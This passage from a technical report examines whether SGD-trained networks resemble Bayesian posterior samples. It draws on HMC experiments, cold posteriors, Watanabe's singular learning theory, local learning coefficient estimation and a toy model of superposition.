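| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% | 78.0% |

(Agreement is the share of images on which two methods predict the same class. The HMC row compares one chain with the average of the other two.)

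This design tests averaged predictions and their accuracy. A fair comparison uses the average of 50 SGD networks, because a single network doesn't benefit from averaging. On ordinary images, that average's predictions agreed with HMC's as often as SGLD's did, although SGLD is meant to sample the posterior. Both agreed with HMC less often than HMC chains agreed with each other. Since very different distributions can have similar averages, the result doesn't show that individual SGD networks are distributed like posterior samples.

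In the paper, HMC had the highest accuracy of the four methods on ordinary test images. It was worse only on corrupted images, which come from a different distribution than the training data, and Bayes' rule does not guarantee good predictions there. One critic took the paper as evidence that Bayesian ensembles generalize worse than SGD, which is wrong for ordinary test images. The critic concluded that HMC had failed to cover the posterior, because worse generalization would be surprising if good generalization comes from the large volume of simple functions.

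A small example shows how a posterior can do badly after such a change. Suppose 100 pixels are always black in training. The training data don't constrain the weights attached to these pixels, so under the posterior those weights keep their prior variance, 1/5 in this experiment. SGD with weight decay shrinks them towards zero. If corruption adds noise of standard deviation 0.3 to each of these pixels, the output of a linear classifier drawn from the posterior changes by about √(100 × 0.2 × 0.09) = 1.3, enough to reverse many predictions. The output of the SGD solution hardly changes, although the two classifiers could give identical outputs on every uncorrupted image.

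The critic's doubts about convergence are better supported. Izmailov and colleagues used a standard diagnostic, R̂, which compares the variation across chains with the variation within each chain and is close to 1 when the chains agree. It was below 1.1 for 91% of predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but very large for some weights. They acknowledge that the chains do not mix perfectly in weight space.

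Large values for the weights are not necessarily a problem for predictions, because two chains can stay in copies of the same region that differ only in the order of the hidden units. But the predictions also showed signs of incomplete mixing. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the same samples and found that accuracy differed between chains by up to 8% on some corruptions, much more than it varied within each chain.

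The critic's proposed mechanism, that the chains jump between basins so often that they spend too much time in small ones, is less convincing. HMC's accept-or-reject step balances moves in each direction under the posterior, so a chain that crosses often enough spends the right proportion of its time in each basin. A more likely problem is that the chains cross too rarely, so their starting points determine the proportion of samples from each basin.

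### Cold posteriors

A cold posterior is the ordinary posterior raised to a power β greater than 1. It differs slightly from the tempered posterior used so far because it sharpens the prior as well as the likelihood. With a Gaussian prior, β = 10 makes the prior variance ten times smaller.

In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian networks needed β > 1 to predict well, and that at β = 1 they did worse than a single SGD network. Izmailov and colleagues disputed this. Using HMC on film reviews, they tested six temperatures and found that accuracy was highest at β = 1, where it was also higher than that of a single SGD network or an ensemble of them. The test was fairly small, with one chain of 40 samples at each temperature. They also reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues and found that the effect disappeared when they switched off data augmentation, which means training on randomly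 altered copies of each image.

Data augmentation makes it unclear what β = 1 means. If the altered versions of an image carry as much information as K independent examples, the likelihood should count that image K times, which is the same as setting β = K in the tempered posterior. K is hard to determine because the altered versions are highly correlated.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that data augmentation does not account for the effect in all models, and treats the effect as a challenge to both priors and sampling methods. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports a clear benefit from colder posteriors in reinforcement learning, based on tests in simplified Atari games with five temperatures and 50 runs for each. It also cites a proof that tempering does not affect predictive performance when several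 conditions hold, including a large sample.

These experiments test the predictive accuracy of posteriors at different temperatures. They do not measure SGD's own distribution and cannot identify a β for SGD. In the isotropic benchmark, ordinary settings gave β = 0.04, much hotter than the posterior. But SGD networks in such comparisons usually finish training with a learning rate near zero, as those of Izmailov and colleagues did, so their weights in sharp directions resemble draws from a very cold posterior.

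## What Watanabe's theorems can say about a trained endpoint

Watanabe's formulas describe averages over a posterior, but a training run returns one setting of the weights. Even if SGD sampled perfectly from the posterior, its endpoint would be a single draw, whose expected error differs from the one in the best-known theorem.

### Three results about averages

Let w₀ be a setting of the weights with the lowest population loss. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews the main results. The first concerns the free energy, F = −log ∫ φ(w)exp(−nL(w)) dw, which behaves as

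F = nL(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded as n grows.

The volume law explains the terms in λ and m. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing to the integral, so the integral is roughly exp(−nL(w₀)) times V(1/n). The term −log V(1/n) gives λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. A trained endpoint provides only its own loss, not how many nearby weights fit the data equally well.

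The second result concerns predictions made by averaging p(y|x,w) over the posterior, whereas a trained endpoint predicts with a single w. The averaged predictor's expected population loss exceeds the lowest possible value by λ/n, to leading order. This is because the expected loss on the next example equals the increase in average free energy from n to n + 1 examples, and the λ log n term contributes about λ/n to that increase.

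The third result is that the posterior concentrates on small λ. If two regions contain equally good weights, the odds in favour of the one with smaller λ grow as n raised to the difference in λ, apart from logarithmic factors. With a difference of 0.5 and 50,000 examples, that factor is about 220. *Patterning* (2026) describes λ as determining which of several equal-loss algorithms the posterior favours. Because these odds compare probabilities, testing whether SGD follows them requires the endpoints of many runs.

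Larsson summarizes the second and third results by saying that weights from the most singular set minimize the Bayesian generalization error. But every exact minimizer of the population loss has the same population loss, whatever its λ. λ affects the error of the averaged predictor because the average includes the weights around the minimizer.

All three results need assumptions, and *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku, 2025) lists the usual ones, including a bounded weight space, a log-likelihood that is analytic in the weights, and a bound on its variance near the minima. ReLU networks violate the analyticity assumption. Watanabe warns that the variance bound generally fails if the minima are degenerate and no weights reproduce the true distribution, in which case the free energy behaves differently. The theorems also assume that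 the network's size stays fixed as n grows.

### The error of a single draw

Suppose SGD did return an exact draw from the tempered posterior. Watanabe (2009), in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case*, gives the expected excess loss on new data:

- (λ/β + ν)/n for one draw;
- ((λ − ν)/β + ν)/n for predictions averaged over the posterior.

The new quantity ν is the singular fluctuation. It is β/2 times the sum of the posterior variances of log p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w) over the training examples, averaged over datasets in the limit of large n. At β = 1, the averaged predictor has error λ/n, while a single draw from the posterior has error (λ + ν)/n.

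Averaging predictions over posterior samples reduces the error, and the reduction is larger when the samples disagree more. At β = 1, averaging K independent draws gives an error of (λ + ν/K)/n, which falls from (λ + ν)/n for one sample toward Watanabe's λ/n as K grows.

In a correct model with d weights and a non-degenerate minimum, λ = ν = d/2. The best fit to the training data has an expected error of d/(2n) because the data are a random sample. A draw from the posterior adds fluctuation of the same size, for a total of d/n. At β = 0.04, the value in the isotropic example that opens the report, a draw has error 13d/n, which is 26 times that of the best fit. The averaged predictor still has error d/(2n).

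When the minima are degenerate, the best fit no longer has an advantage. Murfet and colleagues write its error as C/n and note that C is generally larger than λ. According to Watanabe's review, C is, under suitable conditions, half the expected maximum of the square of a random Gaussian function over the optimal weights. Intuitively, maximum likelihood selects whichever optimal weights allow the closest fit to the noise in the sample. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010) calls maximum likelihood inappropriate for singular models because the estimate often diverges or generalizes very badly.

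A one-weight example shows where the difference comes from. Let x be standard normal, let y be pure noise of variance 1, and compare the models wx and w³x with a flat prior on w. The log-loss is half the squared error, so λ is 1/2 for the first model and 1/6 for the second. The last three columns give the expected excess loss multiplied by n, with β = 1 where the value depends on β.

| Model | λ | Averaged predictor | One posterior draw | Maximum likelihood |
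|---|---|---|---|---|
| wx | 1/2 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| w³x | 1/6 | 0.167 | 0.445 | 0.500 |

Both models can express every slope, so maximum likelihood gives them identical predictions. Cubing the weight improves only Bayesian prediction, because a flat prior on w puts more probability on slopes near zero, and the true slope is zero. A training run that reaches the exact minimum gets no benefit from the smaller λ.

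Researchers often want to know the gap between test and training loss. The expected gap for one draw is 2ν/n under Watanabe's formulas, since the λ terms cancel. In the cubic model this is 0.556/n, whereas using λ in place of ν would give 0.333/n.

ν can change with the inverse temperature β, so a value from one temperature can't simply be reused at another. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) reports that ν fell as β rose in mixture models and in reduced-rank regression. In the cubic model, by the definition given here, ν instead rises from 1/6 near β = 0 towards 1/2 at large β.

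Murfet and colleagues tested whether averaging over sampled weights improves generalization in small ReLU networks. They trained each network by full-batch gradient descent, froze the early layers, and used a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample only the last one or two layers, at most 18 weights. Even this partial averaging generalized better than the single trained network.

### When the learning rate sets the sample size

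If SGD sampled from a Gibbs distribution with temperature τ, the volume argument would still work, with V(τ) in place of V(1/n). The free energy would become

L(w₀)/τ + λ log(1/τ) − (m − 1) log log(1/τ) + a bounded term.

So 1/τ replaces n as the effective sample size. In the isotropic benchmark, 1/τ = 2/(Tc), which depends on the learning rate and the batch size but not on the number of examples. With τ = 0.0005, the effective sample size is 2,000, even though the dataset has 50,000 examples. Halving the learning rate doubles the effective sample size.

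Substituting β = 1/(nτ) into the single-draw formula gives an expected error of

λτ + ν/n.

At a constant learning rate, the first term doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. With λ = 100 and τ = 0.0005, it is 0.05, while the second term would be 0.002 if ν were also 100. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training removes the first term if the distribution of the weights stays close to the stationary one as the rate falls. But the endpoint is then close to a point estimate, and λ/n isn't the error of a point estimate either.

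Temperature also affects how closely the training loss that SGD follows resembles the population loss that defines λ. If K is the excess population loss at w, the excess training loss is K − √(K/n) ξ, where ξ is a random function of order one. At K = τ, the random part is about √β times K. When β = 0.04 this is about a fifth of K, so the training loss still roughly follows the geometry of the population loss, but when β = 1 the random part is about as large as K itself.

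Hayashi and colleagues describe an estimator of λ that could be adapted to test whether SGD samples from a Gibbs distribution. At low temperature, the excess loss under a Gibbs distribution with m = 1 has mean λτ and variance λτ², so the squared mean divided by the variance is λ. This ratio can be computed without knowing the temperature. One could record the loss during a long run at a constant learning rate, compute the ratio, and compare it with a separate estimate of λ. In the two-weight example with A = C = diag(100, 1), λ is 1 but the ratio under SGD is 0.51, which correctly rules out a Gibbs distribution. Computing the excess loss requires the minimum loss, which is hard to find if the run never settles.

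Replacing n by 1/τ requires a single temperature. The anisotropic noise in trained networks rules this out near a quadratic minimum, and the formula in *Almost Bayesian* does not determine a single temperature.

### Khan and Rue's learning rule

Levine offers a different reason to think SGD and Bayesian learning are close, namely that Khan and Rue derive SGD and many other optimizers as approximations to one Bayesian update rule. The rule is a form of variational inference that lowers the free energy U − τH within a family of simple distributions q. Only a Gibbs distribution minimizes this free energy exactly.

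To obtain gradient descent, restrict q to Gaussians with a fixed covariance, such as the identity matrix, and let only the centre μ move. The entropy is then constant and drops out of the problem. A step on what remains moves μ against the average of ∇L under q. Replacing that average by the gradient at the centre gives

μ ← μ − η∇L(μ),

and using a minibatch gradient turns this into SGD.

In this derivation, the weights that SGD stores are the centre of q, not a sample from it, and training never corrects the assumed width of q. If L = ½w², with 50,000 examples, T = 0.001 and c = 1, then q has variance 1, the posterior has variance 0.00002, and SGD's stationary distribution has variance 0.0005. The derivation concerns only q, and doesn't describe the stationary distribution, which depends on minibatch noise that the derivation doesn't include.

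The rule could still be a good guide to designing optimizers. Versions that also adjust the covariance can approximate the posterior's width near a quadratic minimum, and their updates include curvature information that plain SGD lacks. But deriving one step as an approximate Bayesian update does not determine the distribution of the weights after many steps, so it can't show that Watanabe's theorems apply to an endpoint.

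### Measuring λ near an endpoint

The local learning coefficient λ is a property of the loss around w*, as curvature is, so it doesn't depend on how training found the point. Lau and colleagues interpret λ without using a posterior, as the number of extra bits needed to describe the weights when the permitted excess loss, already small, is halved. They also prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged, though it can change the Hessian's eigenvalues.

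A posterior comes in only as a measuring device. To keep samples near w*, Lau and colleagues add a Gaussian tether of strength γ and sample from

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²), with β = 1/log n.

The estimate, from SGLD samples as before, is

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L over the samples − L(w*)).

The tether affects the answer. In a direction with curvature a, the sampled variance is 1/(nβa + γ), so the direction contributes

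½ · nβa/(nβa + γ)

to λ̂ instead of the exact ½. With 50,000 examples nβ is about 4,600. A direction with curvature 0.001 contributes 0.41 if γ = 1 but only 0.02 if γ = 100. The estimate therefore counts directions whose curvature is above roughly γ/(nβ), and two values of λ̂ are comparable only if they use similar settings.

The sampler adds its own error, including the excess variance of SGLD at a constant learning rate. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that SGLD-based estimation has no convergence guarantee and that calibrating its settings can take considerable effort when the true λ is unknown. The paper gives an algorithm that computes the exact local coefficient for any polynomial in two weights. These polynomials are far simpler than a neural network, but their exact coefficients can be used to check a sampler's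 estimates.

Lau and colleagues applied the estimator to ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered λ̂ and raised test accuracy, even though most of the training losses had fallen to zero. A Gibbs distribution would show the same tendency, since a higher temperature gives volume more influence relative to loss. But the noise-driven drift towards flat minima and the collapse of duplicate units could also lower λ̂, and neither requires SGD to sample from a posterior. The results therefore don't establish why training settings change the local geometry.

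Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, call the tethered posterior around a training checkpoint the checkpoint's "local Bayesian model". The name should be read with care, because training has already used the data to choose the centre of this model's prior. In effect, the local model describes how a Bayesian confined to the checkpoint's neighbourhood would respond to the data.

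Such a model can still make useful predictions about ordinary training. Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer with 15 million weights on 16×16 grids in which a path of occupied cells connects the bottom to the top. The underlying density of occupied cells varied from 0.35 to 0.6. At several checkpoints they estimated a susceptibility, which measures how the average loss over the local posterior responds to a change in that density. The results suggested that sparser grids make it easier to learn about the connecting path. When they retrained the network on data weighted towards sparse grids, it learned to generate connected paths faster. Weighting the data towards dense grids slowed it down. This supports using the local posterior as a probe, but the experiment did not test how often SGD visits a region.

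Two endpoints can also be compared by computing nL + λ̂ log n for each, where L is the loss and λ̂ is the estimated LLC. The lower value indicates which neighbourhood a posterior would favour, but the estimate omits a constant that can matter at realistic n. The comparison is valid even if SGD reaches the other endpoint in every run.

### Polygons in a toy model

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) compared the posterior with SGD in a model small enough to calculate λ exactly. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two hidden numbers and then reconstructs them. It represents each input as an arrow in the plane, and good solutions spread the arrows out so that they interfere little.

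The important solutions are regular polygons. In a 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a pentagon and the sixth input is not represented. A 6-gon represents all six inputs. The solution called 5⁺ is a 5-gon in which the bias for the sixth input has a particular positive value.

| Solution | λ | Population loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺ | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

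Moving from the 5-gon to the 6-gon fixes one arrow's two weights and one bias. Three directions that were free now affect the loss, so λ rises by 3/2.

The posterior should put more probability on the 5-gon when the sample size n is small and on the 6-gon when n is large. Chen and colleagues predicted a switch near n = 600. They sampled the posterior for 10 datasets at each sample size and saw the switch between 600 and 700.

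This is good evidence that the free energy formula can work at moderate n, although the agreement depends on more than λ. Setting 0.02055n equal to 1.5 log n, which uses only the two leading terms, puts the switch near 450. Each unit of difference between the constants in the two free energies moves it by about 60 examples. (Halving the loss, to match the Gaussian likelihood that the paper states, would put it near 1,000.)

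Chen and colleagues ran SGD on a fixed dataset of 1,000 examples, with a learning rate of 0.005 and batches of 20. Some runs started near 4-gons and lasted 4,500 epochs. Another 400 runs started from posterior samples for n = 100 and lasted 5,000 epochs. The loss stayed on plateaus, which matched the calculated polygons, and then dropped suddenly. At each drop, λ̂ rose. Chen and colleagues call this pattern "opposing staircases".

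The same polygons therefore appear in both kinds of learning, as critical points of the loss where gradient descent slows down and as points around which the posterior concentrates. SGD's transitions between polygons match the posterior's less closely. One observed sequence went from 4-gons to the 5-gon and then to 5⁺, but Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, which is the clearest transition in the posterior. They suggest that this transition may have a low probability per step.

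With 1,000 examples, the posterior is past that switch. The 6-gon has the same λ as 5⁺ and a lower loss, so the leading terms favour it by a factor of at least several hundred. Runs that ended at 5⁺ were therefore in a region that has little posterior probability for the same data. Here the theory correctly identifies the candidates but doesn't predict which one SGD returns.

Chen and colleagues propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever SGD moves from one critical point to another, there is some sample size at which the posterior switches from putting more mass near the first point to putting more near the second. They think every transition they observed has such an antecedent, except possibly two among the 4-gons, where their analysis was inconclusive.

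The hypothesis is weak because almost any move to lower loss and higher λ satisfies it. The loss term dominates for large n. For smaller n, the difference in λ can reverse the preference, provided the constants allow it. The hypothesis's main testable claim is therefore that λ rises when SGD lowers the loss. A transition that lowered both the loss and λ would be a counterexample, unless the constants explained it.

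### What opposing staircases can test

Elliott and colleagues make the best case for applying the theory to SGD. They treat Bayesian learning as an idealized model, derive qualitative predictions from it, and test them on real training. They don't assume that SGD samples from a posterior.

The free energy formula has been extended to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, takes the place of the loss. The theory predicts that agents will move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

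They tested this in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. The agent first learned to move up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. At the transitions, regret fell sharply and the estimated LLC rose. This is a success for the qualitative prediction, since the definition of the LLC doesn't require it to rise when an agent improves.

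But plain gradient descent also learns in stages. Levine describes the exact solution for deep linear networks with small initial weights and no minibatch noise. In a two-layer network, the learned strength a of a singular direction with target strength s follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a),

in suitable time units. Starting from a tiny a₀, it takes a time of about log(s/a₀)/(2s) to learn the direction, so the network learns strong directions first. A posterior has the same order of preference for a different reason. Learning the direction lowers the loss by s²/2, which pays for an increase Δλ in complexity once ns²/2 exceeds Δλ log n.

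Simple structure appearing before complex structure is therefore not enough to distinguish the two explanations, but they also predict different scaling. Making a direction ten times weaker multiplies the required training time under gradient descent by about ten, while it multiplies the number of examples required for the posterior by more than a hundred. One could also train with full batches, or change the dataset size while keeping the learning rate and batch size fixed, and see whether the transitions move as the Bayesian account predicts.

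Levine notes that the two accounts are hard to connect partly because of how λ is defined. Plateaus often occur at saddles, where some directions lead downhill. The set of nearby weights with loss no more than ε above the saddle's then doesn't shrink to nothing as ε falls, so the LLC is undefined. The estimator still returns a number, but samples with lower loss than the saddle push it below zero. Chen and colleagues obtained negative estimates at their most degenerate critical points and relied on the order of the estimates rather than their values.

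Levine suggests a possible replacement, the exponent for the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. This exponent can't produce a staircase with many rising steps, so some other invariant would be needed. Near a saddle, the loss equals the saddle's along a surface, and the layer around that surface has a volume at least proportional to ε, so the exponent is never above 1. In a two-layer network with one weight per layer and the loss ½(s − uw)², the exponent even falls, from 1 at the saddle to 1/2 at the minimum.

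### Finite data and inexact singularities

Dmitry Vaintrob raises a different objection to applying the theory in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Vaintrob accepts that neural networks learn in a roughly Bayesian way, up to a change of temperature, but argues that Watanabe's limit would often be a poor guide even then. This objection would hold even if SGD sampled perfectly from the posterior.

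One part of the argument is that a small change to the loss can remove exact degeneracy. For example, if L = w⁴ + δw² with a small positive δ, the curvature at the minimum is positive, so λ = 1/2. But at any excess loss well above δ², the quartic term dominates and the volume grows as if λ were 1/4. With δ = 0.01 and n = 50,000, the estimator's temperature, log n/n, is about 0.0002, close to the crossover at 0.0001. Without a tether, λ̂ would be about 0.34, between the two values. Symmetries of the architecture do create exact degeneracy, but Vaintrob argues that their effect is small compared with the effects measured in experiments.

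The problem is worse for models with many weights. The limit assumes a fixed number of weights while the sample size n grows, and Vaintrob notes that in the worst case the n needed for the theorem to be accurate is exponential in some power of the number of weights. Because the worst case may not be typical, Vaintrob also gives two examples where the approximation appears to fail.

In the first, a network learns modular addition. Vaintrob cites an analysis of its Bayesian learning in which each neuron's incoming weights behave approximately like an independent draw from a fixed distribution. The leading part of the free energy then depends on the number of neurons and the shape of that distribution, not on a single singular point. The coefficient corresponding to λ is a numerical integral, whereas Watanabe's λ is always rational.

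The second example approximates a weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The theory gives a clear answer if some of the matrix's singular values are exactly zero and the others are well above the resolution of the data. But Vaintrob says that most singular values in trained networks follow a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, doubling i reduces the singular value by only 24%, so there is no natural cutoff between large values and those that can be treated as zero. Vaintrob reports that setting the tail to zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, though the essay omits most of the calculation.

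These objections apply less to λ̂ itself than to its interpretation as Watanabe's λ. The average excess loss at a stated temperature is well defined whether or not the minimum is exactly singular. Vaintrob praises much of the experimental work and would describe its results in terms from physics: free energies, heat capacities and responses to perturbation. Varying β can distinguish the two interpretations. If a singular point controls the local posterior, λ̂ should level off over a suitable range of β, but Vaintrob believes that it does not in the cases of interest.
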